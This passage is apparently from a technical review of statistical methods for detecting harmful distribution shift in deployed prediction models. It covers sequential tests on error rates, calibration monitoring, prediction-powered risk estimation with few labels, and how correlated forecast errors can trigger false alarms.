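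When the distribution keeps drifting, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas monitors the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. If the error is 5.4% for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 12.4%, the average takes about 19,000 more predictions to pass 10%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm.

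Farran keeps the lifetime guarantee by dividing the starting capital among all possible start times, so later starts get less. A bet that starts at step 10,000 has to grow by a factor of about two billion to cause an alarm, instead of 20, which takes roughly seven times as many examples at the same growth rate. Farran's monitor tests for changes in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. It needs no reference data, but it doesn't raise an alarm if the model was badly calibrated from the start and stays that way. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors calibration in credit scoring with a method unaffected by changes in the overall number of defaults.

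### Monitoring with few or no labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels needed. They use a second model to label a large set of new inputs, then use a small set with true labels to estimate and remove the resulting bias. This correction keeps the risk estimate unbiased, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes the test less likely to detect a real problem quickly.

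*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no new labels. Zhang and colleagues object that guarantees for such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. Some assumption is necessary, because swapping the labels, as in the two-input example, leaves the unlabelled data unchanged.

Dependence between predictions can also invalidate a monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies forecasting models that adapt while in use and monitor their own scores. Successive forecast errors may be correlated, and overlapping data or the adaptation itself can strengthen the correlation. A monitor that assumes the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, may then raise an alarm because of the correlation even if the forecasts haven't become worse.
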